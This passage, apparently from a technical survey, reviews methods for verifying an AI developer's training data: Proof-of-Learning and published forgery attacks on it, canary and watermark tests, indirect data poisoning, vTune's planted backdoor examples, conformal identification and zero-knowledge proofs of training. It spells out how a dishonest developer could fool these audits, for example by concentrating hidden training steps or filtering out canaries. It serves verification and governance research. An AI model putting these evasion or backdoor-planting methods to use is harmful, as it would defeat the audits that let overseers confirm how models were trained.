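This proves that a best tolerance exists for each step, but gives no way to find it. If the noise had one dimension and were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best tolerance would be 2.58. With a standard deviation of 10, it would be 25.8. In a real training run, the noise has as many dimensions as the model has weights, and its distribution depends on the processor, the software and the current state of the model. A Verifier could repeat one step hundreds of times to estimate the tolerance, but the estimate would apply only to that step on that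 machine. Fang and colleagues describe constructing an optimal rule as an open problem.

They also prove a matching result for misses. For any distribution of false steps, there is a largest tolerance that keeps the miss rate below a chosen limit. If it is smaller than the tolerance needed to accept honest steps, no tolerance can both accept those steps and keep the miss rate below the limit. But a forger chooses its steps after studying the rule, so the Verifier doesn't know their distribution and can't calculate the largest tolerance.

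The continuity condition suggests that deterministic training could help. If training is fully deterministic and the Verifier can match the Prover's set-up, every honest repeat gives the same result, so the tolerance should be zero. This was not realistic in 2021. Jia and colleagues found that the deterministic options in PyTorch, a common training library, reduced the error over a whole ResNet-20 run only from 0.96 to 0.57 and did not help ResNet-50. With more recent software for reproducible training, part of this theoretical problem becomes a matter of engineering work.

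#### Which steps can stand for the rest

Fang and colleagues call a set of steps representative if it contains at least one invalid step whenever the full record does. Checking such a set is as good as checking every step. The full record is representative by definition, so the assumption is that a smaller representative set exists. The Verifier must also be able to find it.

That would require knowing which steps could only have occurred if the others were correct. Optimiser researchers have studied similar questions but haven't settled them. The largest-step rule is applied to each step in isolation, so it can't show which steps depend on others.

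Random selection doesn't produce a representative set either, but a forger who must commit to the record first can't influence what is selected, which is why the random repeats in the 2023 protocol matter.

#### Whether the final weights help a forger

The third assumption offers no protection for models whose loss has a single lowest point, such as the linear models for which the symmetry argument fails. Training a deep network can end at many different sets of weights and can reach each of them by many paths.

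To prove the assumption for deep networks, someone would have to show that no algorithm, including those not yet invented, can use the final weights to find a valid path to them with less computation than training required. Fang and colleagues compare such an algorithm to perfect knowledge transfer, in which one model reproduces another exactly. Existing methods mostly preserve only a model's behaviour on its task.

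They could prove only limited results. One concerns a forger who samples honest training records that all end at the target weights and waits for an unusually cheap one. Let E be the average cost, Var the variance of the cost and c the fraction of the average cost that the forger is willing to pay. For a two-in-three chance of success, the forger needs at least

N = log(1/3) ÷ log(1 − P), where P = Var ÷ ((1 − c)²E²)

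If the compute needed varies between records with a standard deviation of 5% of the average, and the forger wants a record that needs half the average, P is 0.01 and N is about 110. Searching for one such record would therefore take far more compute than training once. But this bound doesn't apply to a forger with a better method than sampling.

The experiments do favour the assumption. Fang and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data with different random starting weights and data orders, then measured the distances between the final weights:

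| | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between independent runs | 71.5 | 58.1 |
| Average length of the weight vector | 55.5 | 44.6 |

Two vectors of equal length at these distances point about 80 degrees apart, so their directions are nearly unrelated. The distances also far exceeded the error from hardware noise. A forger who trains honestly is therefore very unlikely to reach the target by luck. Fang and colleagues also report p-values below 10⁻⁷⁰, but these are only evidence against independent runs ending at identical weights.

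They also tried to reach the target deliberately. When they tested training images one at a time, none moved the forger's model closer to the target, either at the start or after 200 epochs. Artificial data did not solve the problem, because fitting the data and approaching the target tended to conflict. A forger who controlled the optimiser, which the scheme does not permit, got closer but was still far from the target after using as much compute as honest training.

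Fang and colleagues concluded that such methods probably did not yet exist for deep networks, and acknowledged that their study could not cover every attack. Their failures are good evidence about the methods they tried, but weaker evidence about future methods, especially any based on a better theory of optimisation.

Even a proof of the third assumption would do little to verify training data, because a developer who conceals data doesn't need a forgery that takes little compute. Claims about data depend on the record being unique. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if two different records pass for the same weights, the model apparently both did and did not train on the examples that differ. The first two assumptions matter directly, because a Verifier of training data also has to choose a tolerance and which segments to repeat.

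### Repairs to the scheme

Fang and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed tolerance with one that depends on how far the weights moved. If g is the reported movement and g′ is the movement when the Verifier repeats the step, the Verifier accepts only if

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

If both movements have a length of 0.2 but point in opposite directions, the gap between them is 0.4. With a fixed tolerance of 0.5, the Verifier would accept the step. With α = 1, the new limit is 0.2, so the Verifier rejects it. Setting α = 1 rules out any pair of movements more than 60 degrees apart, because an accepted gap must be the shortest side of the triangle it forms with the two movements.

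They report that this rule stopped all current and past attacks. In their published test, it rejected both their own attack on the fixed tolerance and the earlier one by Zhang and colleagues. The rule can't by itself detect a false step that the Verifier never repeats, so the attack on step selection presumably needs a separate remedy.

To check for false alarms, Fang and colleagues trained a model with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, and all five runs passed. With so few runs, the rule could still reject as many as 45% of such runs, at 95% confidence. It also allows large gaps after large movements. With α = 1, it would accept a gap of almost 10 units after a movement of 10. The researchers call the rule a first step and leave open whether a forger could get round even an optimal one.

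The relative error formula in the 2023 protocol works in a similar way. A Verifier can make it stricter by choosing a smaller limit.

Fang and colleagues also recommended that the Prover commit to its data in advance and timestamp the record. A forger would then have to prepare all the data before learning which steps the Verifier will inspect. Choi and colleagues went further by deriving the starting weights and data order from the dataset.

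### What "all known attacks" is worth

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Choi and colleagues say their experiments show that the protocol catches a wide variety of attacks, including "all known attacks" on Proof-of-Learning. Elsewhere they refer to all "scalable published attacks". They tested some of these attacks and answered others by argument:

| Attack on Proof-of-Learning | Answer in the 2023 protocol | Support |
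|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | Weight movement and memorisation | Experiment on GPT-2 |
| Interpolated checkpoints | Memorisation | Experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia 1B |
| Convenient starting weights | Seed derived from the dataset | Argument with an idealised hash function |
| Artificial or reordered data | Seed derived from the dataset | Argument with an idealised hash function |
| Exploiting a fixed tolerance | Error relative to movement | Follows from the formula; no separate experiment |
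| Steering the choice of steps | Random repeats | Probability calculation; no separate experiment |

An argument can be better evidence than an experiment because it may cover attacks nobody has tried. The seed rule, for instance, covers any attack in which the forger must know the weights before choosing the data. But an argument holds only if its premises are true. The abstract also gives the impression that experiments had tested every attack.

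Choi and colleagues also mention a way a Prover might restore the missing memorisation in interpolated checkpoints. They expect it to cause extra weight movement that a Verifier might notice, but do not report testing this. A forger who had read the paper would obviously try this method next, and the claim about known attacks does not cover it.

A list of known attacks depends on who has tried to break the scheme. In 2021, Jia and colleagues' defence could stop the attacks they had evaluated, most of which they had devised themselves, but outsiders found a successful attack the same year. By 2023 the list was longer, but it came mainly from two groups that worked on small image classifiers and studied forgers trying to claim a stolen model rather than conceal training data. A good defence must stop every attack on that list, but doing so is little evidence that it would withstand a serious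 attempt to hide training data.

Defences against adversarial examples have followed the same course on a larger scale. Many published defences stopped the attacks available at the time but failed when other researchers designed attacks specifically for them. The original experiments were often accurate about the attacks they included, but the later adaptive tests showed that those attacks had been too weak to support a general claim of robustness. Su and colleagues' adaptive attack on the 2023 memorisation tests is a smaller example, with the limits already described.

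Some later designs avoid the old attacks by changing what the Verifier checks. In *PoLO* (2025), the Verifier looks for a chain of hidden marks in successive checkpoints instead of repeating training steps. It also checks that the model still performs its task. *PoLO* claims that the known attacks don't work against this protocol, but the claim is based on the protocol's design, not on a test. Those attacks weren't designed to target hidden marks, so even if they don't work, that is little evidence that the marks are secure.

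*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) instead aims for security only against a rational attacker, meaning one who responds to incentives. This narrower claim is easier to defend than one about all feasible adversaries, but it requires a Verifier to know something about what the attacker has to gain.

A single valid counterexample refutes a claim about all forgeries, even if many other attempts have failed. A failed attack shows only that one method did not work for the people who tried it, which might be because the defence is strong or because the attack was poor. The failure is better evidence of a strong defence when the attackers are skilled, know the defence and have enough time to adapt to it.

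Successful attacks need scrutiny too. The 2021 attack worked, but its dependence on the tolerance and the checkpoint interval became clear only when another group tried to reproduce it. Fang and colleagues released the code for their attacks so that others could test them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed assessing their claims and making Proof-of-Learning more robust as future work.

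## Statistical tests with a proven error rate

Some statistical tests come with a theorem that bounds the rate of one kind of error, false attribution, in which the result indicates that a developer trained on data it did not use. A Verifier can't learn how often a test will be wrong from the test's record of stopping known attacks. The theorems don't depend on a theory of deep learning, because their probabilities come from a random choice made outside the training run, such as picking one string from a list of a thousand.

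### Membership inference lacks a comparison

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. It began as an attack on privacy. The most common sign of membership is an unusually low loss on the example, and several research groups have proposed using this as evidence in copyright disputes.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that such evidence is unsound for large commercial models. A low loss means little unless one knows how low it would have been without the example. To make this precise, they imagine a developer who has collected an example x along with everything else, then tosses a coin to decide whether to drop it. If D₀ is the dataset without x, the false attribution rate is

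Pr[the test flags x, given that the developer trained on D₀]

where the probability covers the randomness of training. Researchers can measure this rate for a small model by training many copies on D₀ and counting how often the test flags x. A publisher who suspects a commercial model knows neither D₀ nor the training procedure, and couldn't afford the training anyway.

A Verifier with a full transcript is better placed than the publisher to measure the false attribution rate, because it knows the declared data and settings. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would still need about 300 training runs without a single false attribution.

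Researchers have tried three substitutes for these missing models, and Zhang, Das and colleagues find a fault in each:

- **Newer data.** The tester compares x with text published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer text mentions newer events, so the model may find x more familiar just because x is older.
- **Data from either side of the cut-off.** One group compared scientific preprints from the month before a model's cut-off date with preprints from the month after. This reduces the difference in age, but it works only for data published near the cut-off. The developer may also have collected that source much earlier, in which case none of the suspected preprints were in the training data.
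- **Unpublished drafts.** An author compares the published text with drafts that nobody else has seen. The final version probably differs in quality, and publication also changes what other people write.

They illustrate the last problem with a thought experiment about Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and was equally likely to have picked Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps Wikipedia. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia mentions Harry Potter. Anyone who tested the model by comparing the two names would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained it on the books.

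All three substitutes also test one model on many examples instead of many models on one example. Suppose that half of all models trained without x have a low loss on it, while every other unseen example always has a high loss. The false attribution rate for x is actually 50%, but a tester who checks only the other examples will estimate it at zero.

### Random canaries

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound. The simplest uses a canary, a meaningless string that a data owner plants in its data to look for later. The owner writes down 1,000 strings, picks one at random and hides it in a web page, for instance in code that browsers don't display. To test a suspect model, the owner computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

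If the developer didn't train on the canary, the model's ranking can't depend on which string the owner picked. Some string has to come first, and the owner had a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that one. In general, if X is the set of possible strings and the owner counts any rank up to k as a detection,

false attribution rate ≤ k ÷ |X|

where |X| is the number of strings. A rank in the top 10 out of 1,000 would therefore give a bound of 1%. The result holds for every model, however strangely it behaves, because the owner's choice supplies all the randomness. Nobody has to train a second model.

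The proof requires that the canary be chosen uniformly at random and that the model be independent of that choice. The second condition fails if other people notice the canary and write about it, as they did about Harry Potter, so the canary should carry no information and be visible only to web crawlers. The bound also applies only to a single test. An owner who plants 50 canaries and reports only the best result has about a 5% chance that at least one will rank first by luck.

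### Watermarks and extracted text

A watermark spreads the random choice over a whole text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then has a language model write or rewrite the text with a slight preference for green words. A model trained on the result picks up a trace of this preference, which the owner can detect by counting the green words in its output. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an example in which a passage contains 28 green tokens when about 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of such a count arising by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They also cite work that detected these traces with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked.

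The third kind of evidence is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage of the owner's text. Here the bound is only approximate:

false attribution rate ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations

If an owner tries 1,000 prompts and each has a billion equally plausible continuations, the chance of getting the exact passage by luck is about one in a million. But nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real prompt, and they are not equally likely. The formula therefore mainly explains why reproducing a long, unpredictable passage is convincing evidence of training on it, while continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not. Unlike the other two methods, extraction works on data that the owner published without preparing it for a test.

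### Secrets that never appear in the training data

A developer can defeat some of these methods by stopping its model from repeating training text word for word. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, designed a test that survives this, which they call indirect data poisoning. The owner teaches the model a secret that appears nowhere in the dataset:

1. The owner draws a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of 1 to 10 random tokens.
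2. Using its own language model, it computes the gradient that would teach the response directly. It then searches for 64 other passages whose combined gradient points in nearly the same direction.
3. It scatters copies of these passages through the dataset before releasing it.
4. It gives the suspect model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's ℓ most likely predictions.

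The owner drew each response token at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, so if the developer never used the dataset, each token has a chance of exactly ℓ/V of being among those predictions. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, as in the data-order test, but with ℓ/V in place of one half. With the experiments' vocabulary of 49,136 tokens and ℓ = 20, the chance is about 0.0004 per token. Five matches out of five would have a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷.

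Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights from scratch, on 5 or 10 billion tokens. The planted passages made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. For the largest model, testing four secrets with five response tokens each gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not weaken the result.

The guarantee strictly holds only if the developer uses the same tokenizer as the owner. In a test with a different tokenizer, a 360-million-parameter model still had 59% of the response tokens among its top 20 predictions, but the formula for the p-value no longer strictly applied.

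### Checking a fine-tuning service

*vTune* uses a similar idea to help a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model on a dataset. The customer suspects that the company may return the original model unchanged, and wants proof that it did use the data.

In *vTune*, by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, the customer adds a small number of backdoor examples to the dataset (0.5% of it in the main experiments). Each is a copy of a genuine question and answer, with a trigger phrase added to the end of the question and a signature phrase to the start of the answer. A language model writes both phrases to suit the subject of the dataset, so that they don't stand out. After training, the customer puts about ten of the backdoor questions to the model and checks for the signature. The company passes if the signature appears in at least 10% of the answers.

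Zhang, Pal and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2B and on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, using seven datasets that ranged from recipes to medical questions. The p-values were around 10⁻⁴⁰. They calculated these by assuming that the company knows everything about how the customer generated the signature except the result, and so guesses the most likely phrase. The customer needs to know that phrase's probability, but nobody can search all possible phrases to find it, so the researchers generated 1,600 phrases per dataset and used the highest probability among them. If a more likely phrase exists, the true p-value is higher, so this part of the bound is an estimate. The researchers leave an exact bound to future work.

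A second weakness of the p-values is that the binomial formula requires independent answers, but the design describes one signature for all the backdoor examples. A company that guessed the signature could put it in every answer and pass all the checks. Its chance of passing would then be the chance of a single correct guess, which could be much higher than the formula gives. That chance may still be tiny if the signature is a long, unpredictable phrase, but 10⁻⁴⁰ probably overstates the evidence.

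### Conformal identification

Canaries, watermarks and backdoors all have to be in the data before training begins. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works with ordinary data and aims to produce a list of training examples that contains few mistakes. Its plain-language summary for the ICML 2026 conference presents the method as an answer to the criticism of membership inference, because the method does not try to prove membership one example at a time.

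Their method needs a calibration set, a collection of examples that the developer certainly did not train on. The tester computes a score for each of these n examples and for each candidate, where a low score suggests training. The conformal p-value of a candidate is

p = (1 + number of calibration examples with a score at or below the candidate's) ÷ (n + 1)

If there are 99 calibration examples and only one scores as low as the candidate, p is 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02.

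The p-value is valid if an unused candidate is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The candidate is then equally likely to take any rank from first to hundredth. This assumption replaces the owner's random choice of a canary, and the p-value is valid with any score, even a poor one.

When many candidates are tested, a list of those with small p-values can still be mostly wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a million candidates, of which 1,000 were in the training data. A test that flags 80% of the true ones and only 0.1% of the others would flag about 1,800 candidates, 55.5% of them wrongly. The paper therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method that keeps the expected share of false identifications at or below a chosen level α. It sorts the p-values of the m candidates, finds the largest k for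 which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and selects the k candidates with the smallest p-values.

This procedure is stricter than necessary if many candidates were in the training data. Liu and colleagues estimate the proportion that were from the p-values and relax the threshold accordingly. The original procedure's guarantee holds for any number of candidates, but the relaxed version's is proven only in the limit as the number of candidates grows.

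The experiments covered six language models, from GPT-2 up to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion weights, and two models that also process images. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share of false identifications stayed within the target. On a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, the average was 4.94% against a target of 5%, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method.

The lists left out most of the training data, however. This table gives the percentage of true training passages that the method found in a collection of Wikipedia text called WikiMIA, using the best of three scores:

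| Model | Up to 10% false | Up to 20% false | Up to 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 6.1% | 28.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | 3.7% | 8.9% | 18.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.5% | 10.2% | 24.4% |

The target is also an average that counts an empty list as having no errors. If the method returned an empty list half the time, its other lists could be 20% wrong on average and the method would still meet a target of 10%. With such low detection rates, an auditor should ask how often the list was empty.

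Liu and colleagues met the exchangeability condition in their experiments by randomly dividing the known unseen examples between the calibration set and the candidates. The condition is much harder to meet in a real audit. The trained passages in WikiMIA date from before 2017 and the untrained ones from 2023 or later. An auditor who calibrated on recent articles and tested old ones could mistake an article's age for evidence of training, as in ordinary membership inference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial difference between calibration and test data may invalidate the guarantee.

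The 2023 protocol could provide better calibration data, because its seed rule sets aside a random part of the declared dataset for validation. A Prover who secretly trained on that part would lower the validation scores, making the test more cautious. But the selective skipping that can make the skipped-data bound too low would also break exchangeability, so the test might wrongly indicate that the Prover used the skipped documents.

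### Misses and concealed data

The canary test's bound on the false attribution rate holds even for a model that memorises nothing. Such a model ranks the canary first one time in 1,000 whether or not the developer trained on it, so the test almost always misses a developer who did. The theorem sets no lower limit on the detection rate, which depends on the model and the training, and only experiments can measure it. In one set of tests by Bouaziz and colleagues, the largest model had all of the secret response tokens among its top 20 predictions, while the smallest had 20% of them.

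A dishonest Prover can also lower the detection rate. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Bouaziz and colleagues ran their planted passages through an off-the-shelf quality filter, which classified every one as low quality. A developer who routinely removes low-quality text would delete the evidence without looking for it.

Suppose the Verifier has a copy of a particular collection of code and suspects that the Prover in the running example trained on it. If the collection contains a canary and the model ranks it first among 1,000, the Verifier has good grounds for rejecting the transcript. The theorem limits the risk of rejecting an honest transcript. If the canary ranks 400th, the Prover may have left out the collection, filtered out the canary or trained on it without much effect. Like the memorisation tests, this test doesn't help with a collection that the Verifier doesn't have.

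The bound is more useful when a developer wants credit for using data, for instance a set of safety examples that a regulator requires. A false attribution would then mean accepting a false claim, so the theorem limits one kind of miss. The regulator could plant random canaries in the set before handing it over. But a developer who could recognise the canaries might train on those alone and still pass, so they are evidence about the rest of the set only if they are hard to distinguish from it. *vTune* has the same limitation, and it also warns that failing its test doesn't show that the company skipped the fine-tuning.

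None of these theorems covers the claim that a list of training data is complete. In cryptography, soundness is a bound on the chance of accepting a false statement. A canary test has something like soundness for the statement "the developer used this string", but not for "the developer used nothing else". In the running example, every canary in the declared web text could rank first, with correct p-values, even though the transcript is false.

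## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Canary tests can't rule out extra data, but a zero-knowledge proof of training is designed to, because it ties the committed weights to the committed data. In an exact proof, the statement being proved is false if training used even one undeclared document. The main obstacle is the amount of computation the Prover needs to produce the proof.

### One training step as a proof

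The procedure has four stages:

1. The Prover commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the training program. For a long list, it usually publishes a Merkle root. It hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one fingerprint remains. To reveal one entry out of a million later, it needs only about 20 hashes to connect that entry to the root.
2. A compiler turns the training computation into constraints, which are equations that hold only if every operation gave the right result.
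3. The Prover trains the model, keeps the intermediate values and computes a proof that they satisfy the constraints and match the commitments.
4. The Verifier checks the proof against the commitments without seeing the weights or the data.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the properties that such a proof needs. Completeness means an honest Prover with a true statement can always produce a proof that the Verifier accepts. Soundness means no Prover with feasible computing power can get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the Verifier learns nothing about the secret values beyond the truth of the statement. In the formal requirement for Proof-of-Training-Data, completeness limits the false-alarm rate δ1 and soundness limits the miss rate δ2.

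Take a model with a single weight, w, that predicts wx for an input x. Its loss is ½(wx − y)², where y is the right answer, so the gradient is (wx − y)x. Suppose that w is 3, the learning rate is 1/8 and the batch contains one example, with x = 2 and y = 10. Four constraints describe the step to the new weight, w′:

| Constraint | With the numbers |
|---|---|
| prediction: a = w × x | 6 = 3 × 2 |
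| error: e = a − y | −4 = 6 − 10 |
| gradient: g = e × x | −8 = −4 × 2 |
| update: 8 × (w′ − w) = −g | 8 × (4 − 3) = 8 |

The last line is the usual gradient step, multiplied by 8 to remove the fraction. Further constraints require that w and w′ match the commitments to the old and new weights, and that the example is the dataset entry that the declared order specifies.

Suppose the Prover secretly takes another step on a hidden example with x = 2 and y = 16, which moves the weight from 4 to 6. If it presents 6 as the result of the declared step, the left side of the update constraint is 8 × (6 − 3) = 24, but the right side is still 8. Changing g to −24 would satisfy the update constraint but break the gradient constraint. Changing e as well would break the error constraint. The Prover can't change x or y because it has committed to them.

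A proof system must establish all this without revealing the numbers. Many systems encode the values as polynomials, so that violating any constraint produces a different polynomial from the one an honest Prover would have. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the Verifier compares them at a point chosen randomly from p possibilities, a false claim passes with probability at most d/p. If d is one million and p is about 2²⁵⁵, that probability is less than 10⁻⁷⁰. The Prover mixes random values into the polynomials to hide the real ones.

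These proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed value p, whereas training uses fractions, so most systems round every value to a fixed number of binary places. The proof therefore covers a slightly different computation from the one that graphics processors normally perform.

### What the published systems prove

The first practical protocols handled only very simple models. Garg and colleagues (2023) built one for logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. According to Liang and colleagues, the Garg proof covered the full claim that a declared learning algorithm, run on a committed dataset, produced the committed model.

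Later work produced proofs for neural networks. Kaizen (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a step-by-step proof of 150 epochs would take 118,671 hours, or about 13.5 years. The estimate matches 15 minutes for each of roughly 475,000 steps, so it describes a run that is possible in principle but that nobody has completed.

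Later systems reduced the work by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which changes just a small set of added weights. VeriLoRA (2026) proved single steps of this kind on a model with 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proved a sequence of steps and combined the proofs into one. The table also includes a design for frontier models from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), but nobody has built this design yet.

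| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Proving time | Verification time | Approximations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Weight updates | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step | – | Fixed-point numbers |
| VeriLoRA | Updates to LoRA weights, one step | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds per step | – | Fixed-point numbers |
| Akgül and colleagues | Updates to LoRA weights, whole run | A language model with LoRA ranks of 8 and 16 | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds | Fixed-point numbers, approximate functions, a tolerance |
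| Liang and colleagues | An evaluation of finished weights | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations | Under 0.5 seconds | Whole-number copy of the weights |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | A sample of weight updates | 405 billion weights (planned) | 7 hours per step on 1,024 processors (estimate) | Milliseconds (estimate) | Checks a sample of each result |

The times are not directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware.

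#### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

The proof by Akgül and colleagues covers weight updates. The Prover commits to the dataset, the starting model and a manifest of the data sources, licences and training settings. For each step, it proves that the batch came from the dataset and that it computed the gradient and applied the optimiser as the manifest specifies. Each proof also links the hash of the weights before the step to the hash afterwards, so the Prover can't skip a step or insert one.

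The larger of the two main datasets has 200,000 examples. With batches of 64, one epoch takes 3,125 steps, so proving them one after another would take 15 to 27 hours, though several machines can share the work. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes. The approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2 to 3%.

The statement includes a tolerance for rounding and for the approximate functions. Each new weight only has to lie within an allowed interval, so the theorem does not rule out deviations within that interval. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee and tight ones make the proof larger.

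The tolerance could matter a great deal. By default, the numbers have 14 binary places, so the smallest difference between them is about 0.00006. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a typical AdamW step moves a weight by about 0.0001, which is less than two of those units. If the tolerance were even one unit, a Prover could alter a large part of each update and still pass. The retraining check in Proof-of-Learning had the same weakness, although here the Verifier at least knows exactly what the tolerance permits.

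#### zkLLMPoT

In zkLLMPoT, the Prover commits to a finished model, the Verifier then chooses some text, and the Prover proves the model's loss on that text. Because the commitment comes first, the Prover can't adapt the model to that text. Despite the scheme's name, the proof doesn't show that any training took place. It leaves out the gradients and the optimiser, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training lasted.

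The Prover with the concealed code collection would pass this check, because its model has the stated loss on ordinary web text. The timings also come from separate measurements of the main operations rather than from one proof of the complete evaluation.

The method may still be useful for checking training data when combined with the memorisation tests, which need only the losses on chosen passages at successive checkpoints. zkLLMPoT proves these losses. A Prover could commit to all its checkpoints, wait for the Verifier to pick the passages, and then prove each loss without handing over any weights. At 41 to 59 seconds per proof for a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, 100 passages at two checkpoints would take two to three hours, assuming one proof per passage at each checkpoint. The approach also assumes that rounding the weights doesn't hide the small differences in loss that the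 tests measure. Any conclusion about the training data would still be heuristic, even though the losses were proven.

Tan and colleagues likewise prove a property of the finished model, in their case a measure of how well it should handle unfamiliar data. The proof for VGG-11 took 89 minutes, about 1/80,000 of the time they estimate for proving its training. It was faster mostly because it proves a different and much smaller claim.

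### A design for frontier pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the Prover commit to the entire training run and prove only a random sample of it. They cite an earlier estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Their design targets dense language models, and their calculations use the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1.

Before training, the Prover publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the architecture and training program. The Verifier then picks a random batch from the dataset, and the Prover proves one training step on it. This first proof ties the hashed description to a computation that the Prover's machines can carry out.

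During training, the processors compute Merkle roots of six arrays in every layer at every step, and the Prover publishes them in a chain. A device belonging to the Verifier also hashes the messages that pass between machines, because without this independent record the Prover could publish a consistent set of commitments to a run that never happened.

The Verifier commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it once the chain is fixed. The seed determines which steps the Prover must prove. For each one, the Prover loads the stored weights, repeats the computation and shows that the results match the published roots and the network record. Each copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps requires 81 terabytes. If the seed can select steps from the whole run, the Prover must keep every copy or be able to recreate it exactly.

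Unlike the systems that use fixed-point numbers, this one checks the processor's floating-point arithmetic. It splits each number into three whole numbers, the sign, the exponent and the mantissa (the significant digits), and uses constraints to check that rounding follows the rules. Checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints. Checking all of them would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ per step, so the proof covers only 4,605 randomly chosen entries of a typical matrix product.

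#### What the sampling can miss

If 1% of the entries in a matrix are wrong, the chance that the sample misses them all is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance rises to about 1%, and the Prover would need ten times as many samples to bring it back down.

Sampling the steps adds a larger uncertainty. If 1% of all steps are false, a sample of 1,000 steps has a probability of about 0.00004 of missing all of them. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, a sample of the same size has only a 1% chance of finding it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call the result "detection-grade" and do not claim the near-certainty people usually associate with cryptography.

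A Prover can exploit this by concentrating its deception. In the 18,000-step example, suppose it trains on the concealed code for 50 extra steps between two declared ones. Only one declared transition is then false, because every later step starts from the altered weights and follows the rules. A sample of 1,000 steps would include the false transition 5.6% of the time. The network device should detect the extra messages, unless the Prover took the extra steps on a separate machine.

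A heuristic test could help the proof here. If one transition contained fifty steps' worth of weight movement, it would stand out clearly in the 2023 check on weight movement. The Verifier could then demand a proof of that step, provided it could see the weights or get a proof of how far they moved.

#### Measurements and estimates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the Prover's total overhead at roughly 2 to 10% of the training cost. The largest part comes from making the training deterministic. In their tests on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, using eight H100 processors, this slowed training by 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. DeepSeek's report of minimal overhead makes low figures plausible for much larger runs, too.

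The 0.5 to 1.5% for computing Merkle roots is an estimate for software that still needs optimising. The proving costs are also estimates, and they assume that each processor handles a million constraints per second, which may be optimistic, according to the paper. At that rate, proving one full step would cost about $14,000. Proving a varied set of challenges would cost about $326,000, or about 0.3% of a $100 million training budget. That total is low because very few steps are proved. Proving all 100,000 at the same price would cost $1.4 billion.

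The single-digit figure also leaves out a common way of training large models, in which several processors share each matrix product. Existing deterministic methods for combining their results reduce communication speed by 64 to 89%. The paper says in one place that this could add 6 to 10% to the time of each step, and in another that the effect is probably small. To solve this, it proposes custom software that does not exist yet.

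The forecast of a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months is the least certain number. It depends on coordinated progress on thirteen open problems:

1. Find a faster way to check floating-point matrix products, or prove that there is none.
2. Reduce the 90 constraints per multiplication and addition to between 30 and 50.
3. Produce a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a transformer with at least a million weights, matching the processor's result bit for bit.
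4. Make the gradient calculation for attention deterministic with less than 5% overhead on long sequences. It now costs 23 to 82%.
5. Describe the arithmetic of different chips in a form that can generate the constraints automatically.
6. Build an open, verifiable device that hashes network traffic at 400 gigabits per second.
7. Match the bytes on the network to the arrays they came from.
8. Observe traffic between processors inside the same machine.
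9. Distinguish accidental hardware errors from deliberate changes.
10. Extend the method to mixtures of experts.
11. Extend it to reinforcement learning.
12. Extend it to training spread over several data centres.
13. Convert ordinary training code into the formal description that the proof uses.

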